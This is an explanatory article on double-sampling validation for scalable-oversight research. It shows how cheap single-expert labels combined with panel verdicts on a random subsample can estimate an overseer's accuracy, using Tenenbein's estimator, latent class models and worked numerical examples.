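# Double-sampling validation of AI oversight: cheap expert labels on every item, panel verdicts on a random subsample

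## Scoring an overseer against experts who can be wrong

Double-sampling validation measures how accurately a person or an AI model judges the outputs of AI systems when the answer key may contain mistakes. One expert gives a quick verdict on every output, and a panel of experts gives a slower, more careful verdict on a random sample of them. The method then combines both sets of verdicts to estimate the judge's accuracy. The statistician Aaron Tenenbein proposed the underlying scheme in 1970 for yes-or-no data with some misclassified entries. Here it is used in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task.

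Experiments on AI oversight mostly measure how often an *overseer* judges *items* correctly. An item is an AI output, or a question with a proposed answer. The overseer, which may be a person, a model, or a person working with a model's help, gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item, such as "this answer is correct". *Overseer accuracy* is the share of items on which the verdict matches the truth. To compute it, researchers have to know the truth about each item, and they usually get it from other people, who also make mistakes.

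### Sandwiching and its shortcuts

The standard design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed into an experimental programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary participants then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists or access to anything they have written. At the end, the specialists judge how far the participants succeeded. In the usual example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without help from clinicians.

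In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used published answers instead of specialists to score participants. The multiple-choice questions came from two existing benchmarks, one built largely from practice exams and one testing comprehension of long stories under a five-minute limit. Participants who could chat with a model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided performance by up to 36. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the same substitution across nine tasks and also replaced the human participants with weaker language models. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) restates the protocol and still relies on experts to judge how close the final output comes to what a non-expert user wanted.

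Later work has been less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 participants hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants with a model's help answered 71% correctly, while the model alone answered 75% correctly. The team also reanalysed the 2022 data and suspects that those participants gained partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

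*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also questions whether accuracy is the right thing to measure. A judge who believes whatever the AI asserts would score well because present models are mostly truthful, even though no oversight is taking place. The paper instead proposes measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the true answer rather than the false one. This is the logarithm of the judge's belief in the AI when it is truthful minus the logarithm of that belief when it is lying. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The objection to ranking oversight methods by accuracy alone is fair, but the proposed measure does not solve the labelling problem, because the experimenter still has to know which answer was true.

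### A fact-checking experiment

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task with no answer key. The overseer had to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users was accurate. Paid online participants working alone were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the several participants who rated the same sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

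The team then used the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and the human vote on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On those 280, the human vote was 71.3% accurate and the AI 60.5%, so using the human vote there raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. When the participants could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusions, that figure rose to 91.3%.

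"Right" in all these figures means agreement with what Jain and colleagues called a golden label, the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking. The team reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate. They had chosen to label single sentences rather than whole responses because good labels were easier to collect for sentences, but the design still required 5,754 trained ratings. They expect expert labels to become harder to get as models improve. The differences of interest are also small, with 1.6 points between the AI alone and the AI combined with unaided humans.

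### Where the reference labels come from

Researchers can avoid the expense by creating items whose correct answers they already know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. They found that reading a debate between two AI models raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This method works for facts the researchers can look up, but it is of little use for deciding whether an AI's long argument, or its plan for treating a patient, is sound.

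For material of that kind, an expert has to look at each item, and experts are scarce. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether language models can judge machine-learning research, used human validators to check its items. Because few experts were available, it prioritized covering more items over collecting several independent labels on each.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets for oversight research, shows how unreliable a single expert's answer can be. Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical exam questions, with internet access and a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians agreed with the official answer only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time, and on 97 questions neither of the two chose it. These figures exaggerate ordinary expert error because the researchers had picked the questions so that OpenAI's GPT-4 would fail 80% of them,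 most of the second clinicians were British doctors answering American questions, and the official answers may contain errors.

The same collection includes about 650 programming problems, each with a proposed solution that two programmers checked. In 32 cases the programmers disagreed with each other or agreed on an answer that contradicted the original label, and a university lecturer in computer science made the final decision, a step called adjudication. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators settled 80 of 360 labels by adjudication. The study's main conclusions held when the analysis used only the labels on which the annotators had agreed from the start. A few studies have several experts assess every item. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), the same three PhD-level reviewers assessed all 280 runs of an AI research pipeline.

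A *single-expert label* is one expert's verdict, which is cheap and available on every item but can be wrong. A *panel verdict* is the more expensive verdict that several experts reach after settling their disagreements. It counts as the truth until a later section, which covers panels that make mistakes.

### What one expert's mistakes do to the score

Suppose a study has 1,000 items with a single-expert label on each. The obvious score for an overseer is the share of items on which it agrees with the expert, its *apparent accuracy*. Let the overseer be right on 90% of items and the expert on 80%, and let their errors be independent, so that the expert is no more likely to slip where the overseer slips than anywhere else. The 1,000 items then divide, on average, like this:

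| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Overseer wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The overseer and the expert agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of items). They also agree when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), because with only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones must match. So an overseer that is right 90% of the time appears to score 74%. Out of 1,000 items, it loses credit for 180 on which it was right and the expert was wrong, and gains credit for 20 on which both were wrong.

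Write *a* for the overseer's accuracy and *e* for the expert's. Under independence,

apparent accuracy = *ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) = ½ + (2*e* − 1)(*a* − ½).

The second form shows that an expert who is right 80% of the time shrinks the overseer's measured lead over a coin toss to 0.6 of its real size, here from 40 points to 24. Against this expert, a flawless overseer would score 80%, and an overseer who is right 80% of the time would score 68%. A real gap of 10 points between two overseers would likewise shrink to 6. Even a good reference distorts the score. If 5% of the golden labels in the fact-checking experiment were wrong, independently of the overseer's errors, a score of 91.3% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 95.9%.

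Accuracy also combines two skills that can differ a lot. *Sensitivity* is the chance that a judge says yes when the truth is yes, and *specificity* is the chance that the judge says no when the truth is no. An expert who accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones is 80% accurate if half the answers are correct and 86% accurate if four in five are, even though the expert's skill hasn't changed.

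The distinction affects the 74% as well. Statisticians often assume only *conditional independence*, meaning that, given the truth about an item, one judge's errors don't depend on the other's. If half the answers are correct, the expert just described and an overseer with 98% sensitivity and 82% specificity still have accuracies of 80% and 90%. They agree on 88.4% of the correct answers and 62.8% of the incorrect ones, or 75.6% overall. This exceeds 74% because both judges do worse on incorrect answers, so their mistakes coincide slightly more often than they would by chance.

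The expert and the overseer can make the same mistakes far more often than that. A plausible but false argument may mislead both, or both may have consulted the same AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of experts rating teaching videos with AI assistance, the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's commentary first. The study therefore also reports agreement with a consensus of the ratings the experts gave before seeing any AI output.

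Shared errors raise the apparent score. In the table, if all 100 of the overseer's mistakes fell on items the expert also got wrong, the two would agree on 900 items and the apparent score would be 90%, which happens to be correct. With the same expert, a worse overseer can receive a score that is too high. If it is right on only 700 items and repeats 150 of the expert's 200 mistakes, the two are both right on 650 items and both wrong on 150, so the overseer appears to score 80% when its true accuracy is 70%. In general, the apparent score is too high when the overseer repeats more than half of the expert's errors and too low when it repeats fewer than half. Collecting more single-expert labels will not show which has happened, for reasons the next section gives.

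### Scoring the items twice

Double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, deals with this by giving some items a second score. Every one of the 1,000 items gets a cheap score: 1 if the overseer agrees with the single-expert label, 0 if not. The researchers then send a random 200 of these items, called the *validation subsample*, to the panel. Each of those 200 also gets a true score, which is 1 if the overseer agrees with the panel verdict and 0 if not. In the example, the cheap scores average about 74% and the true scores about 90%. The 200 items with both scores show how often the cheap score differs from the true score, and in which direction. The panel's 200 verdicts alone would give an unbiased estimate, and the cheap scores on the other 800 items are used to make it more precise.

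A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no experiment that measures overseer accuracy in this way. The closest case is a clinical audit by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed patient cases step by step to several AI systems, and a language model rated every decision for potential harm. From 1,289 of these replays they drew 300 at random within strata, with known probabilities. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds scored each decision in the sample, senior physicians settled wide disagreements, and sampling weights scaled the results up to the full set. The language model rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical reference. But the audit's cheap labels come from a model rather than an expert, and it estimates how often AI decisions are unsafe, not how often an overseer's verdicts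 are right.

Other studies use parts of this design. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares AI judges. In a chosen subset, humans rechecked every item that at least one of two judges had got wrong according to the supplied labels, plus a control sample that both had got right. The paper corrects labels only on the rechecked items and treats the result as a sensitivity analysis rather than a new accuracy figure. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) makes a single accuracy estimate from ordinary labels and weaker ones in which a specialist only rules out one possible answer, but it has no panel. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) is closer statistically. It simulates analysts auditing 5%, 10% or 20% of items and adjudicating only some of those, but its subject is data analysis with imperfect human coding, and it tests no overseer.

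## Why cheap labels alone cannot identify accuracy, and how panel verdicts can

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. An overseer's accuracy is not identifiable from the overseer's verdicts and one expert's labels. With a million items instead of 1,000, researchers would know almost exactly how often the overseer and the expert agree, but they still wouldn't know how often the overseer is right.

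The cheap labels alone cannot identify accuracy because there are more unknowns than equations. Each item falls into one of four cells: both judges say yes, only the overseer does, only the expert does, or neither does. The four shares add up to one, so the verdicts provide only three independent numbers. Explaining them takes at least five unknowns: the share of items whose true answer is yes, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Five are enough only if the judges' verdicts are conditionally independent given the true answer. If the judges may share errors, two more unknowns are needed to describe how far their verdicts agree beyond chance, one for the true yeses and one for the true noes, which brings the total to seven.

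### Three worlds with one table

Suppose half the items are truly yes and each judge's sensitivity equals that judge's specificity, so that a single number gives each judge's accuracy. This simplification leaves only two unknowns, but it also makes the table symmetrical, and a symmetrical table contains only one free number, the rate of agreement.

In World A, the overseer is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, with independent errors, as in the earlier example. Both correctly say yes on 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36% of items, and both wrongly say yes on 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%. Both therefore say yes on 37% of items, only the overseer says yes on 13%, only the expert says yes on 13%, and both say no on 37%.

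In World B, the overseer is right 80% of the time and the expert 90%. Swapping the two accuracies doesn't change the table. In World C, the expert is never wrong and the overseer is right 74% of the time. Both then label 0.5 × 0.74 = 37% of items as yes, and the other three cells also match.

These are only three points on a curve. With *a* for the overseer's accuracy and *e* for the expert's, every pair that satisfies

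(2*a* − 1)(2*e* − 1) = 0.48

produces this table. Even if both judges are right more often than wrong, the overseer's accuracy could be anything from 74% to 100%.

Scoring the overseer against the expert's labels gives 74%, which is its true accuracy only in World C. Reporting that score as the overseer's accuracy assumes that the expert is never wrong. Walter and Irwig (1988) review the same problem in medicine in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. They describe the temptation to assume that a senior clinician always diagnoses correctly, at least compared with students, and warn that if the supposedly perfect test does make errors, the analysis will overestimate the other test's error rates.

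The range widens if the judges can share errors. In World D, the overseer is right on 70% of items and the expert on 80%, and both are wrong on 12% of items, where independence would give 6%. They agree on 62% + 12% = 74% of items, and the table is again 0.37, 0.13, 0.13, 0.37. The overseer's true accuracy is now below its apparent accuracy. Even if we knew that the expert is right exactly 80% of the time, the overseer's accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many errors the two share.

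Without assumptions, the overseer's verdicts rule out nothing. The truth might match the verdict on every item or contradict it on every item, and the table would look the same. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models that classify items. If the models' errors may depend on each other in any way, the share of true yeses could be anywhere from 0 to 1, no matter how many models one asks or how often. Assuming that true yeses get yes verdicts at least as often as true noes do doesn't help, because the two could still get them equally often. A 95% confidence interval that achieves its stated coverage under every such pattern of errors must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

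Outside information about a judge's error rates can narrow the range of possible values for the true share of yeses. Suppose a judge says yes to half the items, and separate checks have established that its sensitivity and specificity are each at least 80%. The share of items whose correct answer is yes must then lie between 37.5% and 62.5%.

### Getting by without a panel

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because many diseases have no *gold standard* (an error-free reference test). They found several ways to make the equations solvable, each of which requires an assumption.

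One option is to borrow the expert's error rates from an earlier study. If the expert is known to be right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the formula above gives an overseer accuracy of 90%. But a judge's error rates often change with the material. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three AI judges that assessed whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected each agent's success rate using the same average sensitivity and specificity. Even with the exact averages for the calibration material, the corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents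 correctly in 250 runs.

A second method, from Hui and Walter (1980), divides the items into two groups with different shares of true yeses. Each group gives three free proportions, so there are six in total. If each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two shares of true yeses.

Suppose the true answer is yes for 20% of the items in one group and 80% in the other. In World A, the overseer says yes to 26% of the first group and 74% of the second, while the less accurate expert says yes to 32% and 68%. In World B, the two judges' rates are swapped. In World C, the overseer says yes to 35.6% and 64.4%, and the expert to 20% and 80%. The more accurate judge's yes-rate differs more between the groups, so comparing the groups distinguishes the three worlds.

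The assumption of constant error rates is hard to defend in oversight research. If the two groups were answers from a weak model and a strong one, an obvious choice, the strong model's wrong answers would probably be harder to spot. Both judges' specificity would then be lower in the group with the smaller share of wrong answers. Walter and Irwig give a similar example from breast-cancer screening, where error rates may change with age because breast tissue does.

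Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, applied the method to machine-learning classifiers. Their solution contains a square root whose sign the data don't determine, so the analyst picks whichever answer is plausible. For some data there is no solution. The sign is ambiguous because the data would look the same if every true label were reversed and every judge were usually wrong instead of usually right. Slote and Lee also suggest checking conditional independence with a goodness-of-fit test, but with two judges and two groups, the six unknowns use up all six free proportions, leaving no degrees of freedom for the test.

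### Three labels per item

The third method is to collect more labels on each item. Walter and Irwig counted the free proportions and the unknowns under conditional independence for different numbers of judges. The last column of the table below adds the number of unknowns when judges may share errors in any pattern.

| Judges | Free proportions | Unknowns with conditional independence | Unknowns without it |
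|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

Under independence, three is the smallest number of judges that gives as many observed proportions as unknowns. Walter (2021), in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, named this the "Rule of Three" and showed that it also applies to three observations from a mixture of test methods.

The calculation uses the covariance between two judges, which is the share of items on which both say yes minus the share one would expect if their verdicts were unrelated. For the overseer and the expert, this is 0.37 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12. Let θ be the share of true yeses, and let *J* be a judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that *J* is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. Under conditional independence, the covariance between judges 1 and 2 is

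*c*₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) *J*₁*J*₂.

We can now add a second expert who is right 75% of the time. In World A, the overseer's *J* is 0.8 and the experts' *J* values are 0.6 and 0.5. The overseer's covariances with the experts are 0.12 and 0.10, and the experts' covariance with each other is 0.075. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third cancels the experts' *J* values and leaves θ(1 − θ) times the square of the overseer's *J*, which here equals 0.16. With θ at one half, the overseer's *J* must be 0.8, which means 90% accuracy. The same steps give 80% in World B and 74% in World C. When θ is unknown, the joint pattern of all three verdicts supplies the missing equation.

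This calculation fails if the two experts share even slightly more errors than independence would give. Suppose both are wrong on 8% of items instead of the 5% expected under independence, and the overseer's errors are independent of theirs. The experts' covariance rises from 0.075 to 0.105. The calculation then puts the overseer's accuracy at 83.8% instead of 90% and the first expert's at 85.5% instead of 80%, so the overseer wrongly appears less accurate than the first expert. The solution still fits the three-judge table perfectly, so researchers would have no warning that it is wrong.

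Walter and Irwig describe a case where this may have happened. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. Under the independence model, they missed an estimated 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of true cases. The second reader may have been less skilled or used different criteria, but the results are also consistent with the first and third readers making the same mistakes. Walter and Irwig note that people with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients.

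Asking one language model three times is cheaper than asking three experts, but the model's answers are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge 250 answers ten times each under three prompt conditions. On the 150 answers from a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers never contained the value computed from human labels.

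Zhang and Martinez then added a single number for the correlation between repeated ratings. This raised the intervals' coverage to 90% on the balanced test set, but also increased the number of ratings required. When the correlation is unknown, four ratings per item are not always enough, but five almost always are.

### Why the pattern of shared errors is hard to learn

All these calculations use *latent class models*, which treat the truth about each item as hidden and estimate the share of true yeses and the error rates that best reproduce the observed verdicts. With four or more judges, there are more observed proportions than the independence model needs, so researchers can check how well it fits or add terms for shared errors. But there are never enough proportions to estimate every possible pattern of shared errors, as the last column of the table shows, so researchers have to choose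 a pattern to assume.

Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, describe two common models. In the first, each case has a hidden characteristic, such as disease severity, that affects all the tests. In the second, some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and the tests err independently on the rest. For AI oversight, the first would fit items that vary smoothly in difficulty, and the second a mixture of obvious and difficult items.

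Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong pattern of dependence among errors can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the share of true yeses. The data may not show which pattern is right, because with few tests, models that assume different patterns can fit about equally well. Walter and Irwig had already noted that a statistical test for independent errors may have little power, and that a poor fit can have causes other than dependence.

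Albert and Dodd advise researchers to report the range of estimates from several models. That is sensible when nothing better is available, but all the models can be wrong at the same time. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated studies of five tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. In one scenario, 8% of 250 people were infected and a hidden characteristic of each person affected all five test results. Without any verified cases, the models gave similar estimates, yet the expected errors in sensitivity ranged from 40 points too low to 20 points too high. Even the model with the correct pattern of dependence could estimate an infection rate as high as 37.5%.

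Using the models is still better than ignoring the expert's errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, another simulation study, found that wrongly assuming conditional independence does much less damage than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. Torrance-Rynard found in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* that the resulting bias is often fairly small. It can be more serious when true yeses are rare and specificity is low, as would be the case in an oversight study that looks for rare flaws with judges who raise many false alarms.

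However, there is little reason to expect AI judges to be independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes the failures they have in common to shared pretraining data, architectures and prompt templates.

### What the panel adds

Now send a random 200 of the 1,000 items to the panel. In all four worlds, the overseer and the expert agree on about 148 of these and disagree on about 52. The panel's verdicts on them differ from one world to the next:

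| World | Panel sides with overseer, of 52 disagreements | Panel rejects the shared verdict, of 148 agreements | Overseer right, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: overseer 90%, expert 80% | 36 (69%) | 4 | 180 |
| B: overseer 80%, expert 90% | 16 (31%) | 4 | 160 |
| C: overseer 74%, expert 100% | 0 (0%) | 0 | 148 |
| D: overseer 70%, expert 80%, shared errors | 16 (31%) | 24 | 140 |

The panel has to rule on some items where the overseer and the expert agree, as well as on disputed items. Ruling only on disputed items would cost less and would be enough to separate Worlds A, B and C, but it would not separate World B from World D. The panel sides with the overseer in 16 of the 52 disputes in both of those worlds, although the overseer's accuracy differs by ten points. The two worlds differ only in the errors that the overseer and the expert share, which are all on items where they agree.

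With panel verdicts, the subsample also yields all seven unknowns without conditional independence. In World D, the 200 items would divide like this, on average:

| | Both yes | Only overseer yes | Only expert yes | Both no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel yes | 62 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 100 |
| Panel no | 12 | 18 | 8 | 62 | 100 |

These counts give five of the unknowns. Half of the panel's verdicts are yes, so the share of true yeses is 50%. Of the 100 true yeses, the overseer accepts 62 + 8 = 70 and the expert accepts 62 + 18 = 80, so their sensitivities are 70% and 80%. The second row gives their specificities in the same way, also 70% and 80%.

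The last two measure the shared errors. If the judges' errors were independent, they would jointly accept 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the true yeses. They jointly accept 62%, an excess of 6 points, and the excess on the true noes is the same. In World A, both excesses would be zero. Researchers can therefore measure the dependence that they would have to assume with label-free methods.

With panel verdicts, there are as many free proportions as unknowns for any number of judges, without assuming conditional independence. A panel verdict splits every cell of the judges' table in two, so two judges and a panel produce eight cells and seven free proportions. For three judges, the panel raises the number of free proportions from 7 to 15, and for four, from 15 to 31. Another fallible judge would also split every cell, but would add unknown error rates and new ways to share errors. The panel adds neither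 as long as its verdicts count as the truth.

With only 200 panel verdicts, these estimates still vary by chance, which is why Tenenbein's estimator also uses the other 800 cheap labels.

### How small a verified fraction can be

Researchers can also combine partial verification with a latent class model. Four years after warning about such models, Albert and Dodd extended two kinds of them in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008) to include gold-standard results for some of the cases. They fitted the models to the verified and unverified cases together. Their simulations used six tests that all had the same sensitivity and specificity. They considered both verification completely at random and verification that depended on a case's test results. They also applied the method to a study of digital radiography for gastric cancer.

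Partial verification made it easier to tell competing models apart. It also made the choice between them less important. The US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the error estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence.

Koukounari and colleagues tested the idea under less uniform conditions, with five tests whose sensitivities ranged from 60% to 95% and whose specificities ranged from 45% to 99%. They verified none, 20% or 50% of the cases, in samples of 250 or 1,000. Verifying 20% greatly improved the estimates, although the sensitivity estimates could still be wrong by up to 10 points in samples of 250. In samples of 1,000, the size of the running example, they judged the remaining bias potentially negligible. With 50% verified, the specificity estimates had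 little bias whichever model they fitted. Verifying no cases generally harmed the estimates more than fitting the wrong model did.

Ameur and colleagues found a similar advantage when they simulated three AI judges whose errors became increasingly dependent. The average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while that of an estimate using human labels on a random 10% of the cases stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. They recommend random human audits as the default whenever there is a budget for them, with the three-judge method as a supplementary check. The label-free method could report a range instead of a single figure, but only if someone set a limit on the dependence using information other than the three judges' verdicts.

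Verified items also resolve the mirror-image problem. Zhang and Martinez proved that if the truth is known for a suitably selected subset, two ratings per item are enough to identify their model, even for a judge that is wrong more often than right. But identifying the model doesn't guarantee that we can tell which individual verdicts are wrong. When a judge accepted correct and incorrect answers at similar rates, the labelled subset improved the estimated share of correct answers but not the classification of individual answers.

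### Correcting an AI judge for its preferences

Many evaluations ask a language model which of two answers is better, but the model may favour longer or more elaborate answers regardless of quality. Evaluators often try to correct for this preference by estimating it from the comparisons and subtracting it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that such comparisons contain no information for separating quality from preference.

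In the usual statistical model, the probability that the judge picks answer *a* over answer *b* depends on

(θ*ₐ* − θ*_b*) + *c*(*xₐ* − *x_b*) + κ.

Here θ is an answer's quality, *x* records whether the answer is elaborate, *c* is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Raising the quality score of every elaborate answer and lowering *c* by the same amount leaves the prediction for every comparison unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish an unbiased judge of good elaborate answers from a biased judge of mediocre ones. The data do identify κ, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

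Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real comparisons. They varied *c*, refitted the quality scores each time, and found no change in how well the model fitted the data. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The usual software still returns a single "debiased" score because it starts by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated. Where that assumption is false, the correction can do harm. On a set of machine-written summaries in which longer ones tended to be better, the method found 43% of the best summaries with the correction, down from 52% without it.

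One remedy is to have the judge compare two versions of the same answer. Xu and colleagues wrote each answer in a terse and an elaborate version with the same content. Because the two versions are equal in quality, the judge's choice directly reveals the preference for one style. The information about *c*, which had been exactly zero, increased steadily as they added more such pairs. This works for a bias that researchers can name and vary without changing quality. They cannot do the same for an expert's susceptibility to plausible but false arguments, because changing whether an argument is sound changes the correct verdict.

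The other remedy, like the panel, uses trusted labels on a few comparisons. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if it agreed with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With five trusted labels, this rule allowed a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. But ten labels were too few to get most of the benefit. In the sets where the correction would have helped, the rule allowed it only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40.

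## Tenenbein's estimator, step by step

In 1970, Tenenbein considered how to estimate *p*, the share of units that truly belong to one of two categories, when an expensive classification method is always right and a cheap one sometimes makes mistakes. Tenenbein proposed using the cheap method on all *N* units and the expensive one on a random *n* of them. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, describe this double-sampling design as the typical one when a perfect classifier exists. As Evans, Guttman and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, it can give a more precise estimate than the expensive method alone for the same budget. Tenenbein also worked out the best *n* and *N* for given prices.

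In an oversight study, the units are the items, and *p* is the overseer's accuracy, written as *a* in the earlier formulas. As before, an item's cheap score records whether the overseer agrees with the single expert, and its true score records whether the overseer agrees with the panel.

Suppose the overseer and the expert agree on 740 of the 1,000 items and disagree on 260. The researchers send a random 200 of the items to the panel. On average, such a sample would contain 148 agreed items and 52 disputed ones, but this one contains 140 and 60.

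| | All items | Sent to panel | Panel upholds overseer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer and expert agree | 740 | 140 | 136 | 97.1% |
| Overseer and expert disagree | 260 | 60 | 42 | 70.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 178 | 89.0% |

### Splitting the likelihood

Tenenbein used *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values of the unknowns that make the observed data most probable. The obvious unknowns, *p* and the two error rates of the cheap score, make the algebra awkward because all three appear in the chance of agreement for an item that the panel never saw. That chance is a sum of two terms, one for the case where the overseer is right and one for the case where it is wrong. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study the same design with a language model as the cheap judge and human labels as the truth. They write the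 likelihood in terms of these three unknowns and maximize it numerically.

A different set of unknowns gives the answer without a computer. Let *w* be the chance that the overseer and the expert agree on an item. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the overseer is right when they agree, and *r*₀ the chance that it is right when they disagree. The overseer's accuracy is then

*p* = *w* *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) *r*₀.

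Each of the 800 items without a panel verdict contributes a factor of *w* to the likelihood if the judges agree (600 items) or 1 − *w* if they don't (200 items). An item with a panel verdict contributes two factors. If the judges agree and the panel upholds them, for instance, the factors are *w* and *r*₁. Multiplying the factors for all 1,000 items gives

*w*⁷⁴⁰ (1 − *w*)²⁶⁰ × *r*₁¹³⁶ (1 − *r*₁)⁴ × *r*₀⁴² (1 − *r*₀)¹⁸.

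This product has three parts, each with one unknown, so we can maximize each part separately. The part *r*₁¹³⁶ (1 − *r*₁)⁴ is largest when *r*₁ equals the observed proportion, 136/140. Likewise, the best estimate of *w* is 740/1,000 and the best estimate of *r*₀ is 42/60. The estimate of *w* uses all 1,000 cheap scores, but the estimates of *r*₁ and *r*₀ use only the panel's 200 items.

Solving for *w*, *r*₁ and *r*₀ instead of *p* and the error rates does not change the answer. Tzavidis and Lin (2006), in *Estimating from Cross-Sectional Categorical Data Subject to Misclassification and Double Sampling*, point out that in an unrestricted model like this one, each set of values for *w*, *r*₁ and *r*₀ corresponds to exactly one set of values for *p* and the error rates. The derivation makes no assumption about whether the overseer's errors are independent of the expert's. It does assume that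 *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the same for the items the panel saw as for the rest, so the researchers must draw the 200 at random.

### The estimate for the 1,000 items

Putting the three proportions into the formula for *p* gives

0.74 × 136/140 + 0.26 × 42/60 = 0.719 + 0.182 = 0.901.

In general, if *N*₁ of the *N* items have a cheap score of 1 and *N*₀ have a cheap score of 0, the estimate is

(*N*₁/*N*) × (panel's rate in group 1) + (*N*₀/*N*) × (panel's rate in group 0).

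The overseer's apparent accuracy was 0.740. The panel's 200 verdicts alone would give 178/200 = 0.890, and the other 800 cheap scores move that estimate by only 1.1 points, so almost all of the correction comes from the panel.

Those 1.1 points are needed because, by chance, disputed items make up 30% of the subsample but only 26% of the full set. The overseer does worse on disputed items, so the panel's raw average is a little too low. Weighting them at 26% raises the estimate by 0.04 × (0.971 − 0.700) = 0.011. If the subsample had contained exactly 148 agreed and 52 disputed items, the panel's average and the combined estimate would have been identical.

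Survey statisticians call this kind of reweighting *post-stratification*. They draw a sample without regard to the groups, sort it into groups afterwards, and weight each group by its known share of the population. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, identified Tenenbein's estimator as an example. Swensen was working on Norwegian labour statistics. Administrative registers recorded whether each person was in the labour force, but not accurately enough for official figures, so the registers were used for the weights and quarterly interviews with a sample of people provided the accurate answers.

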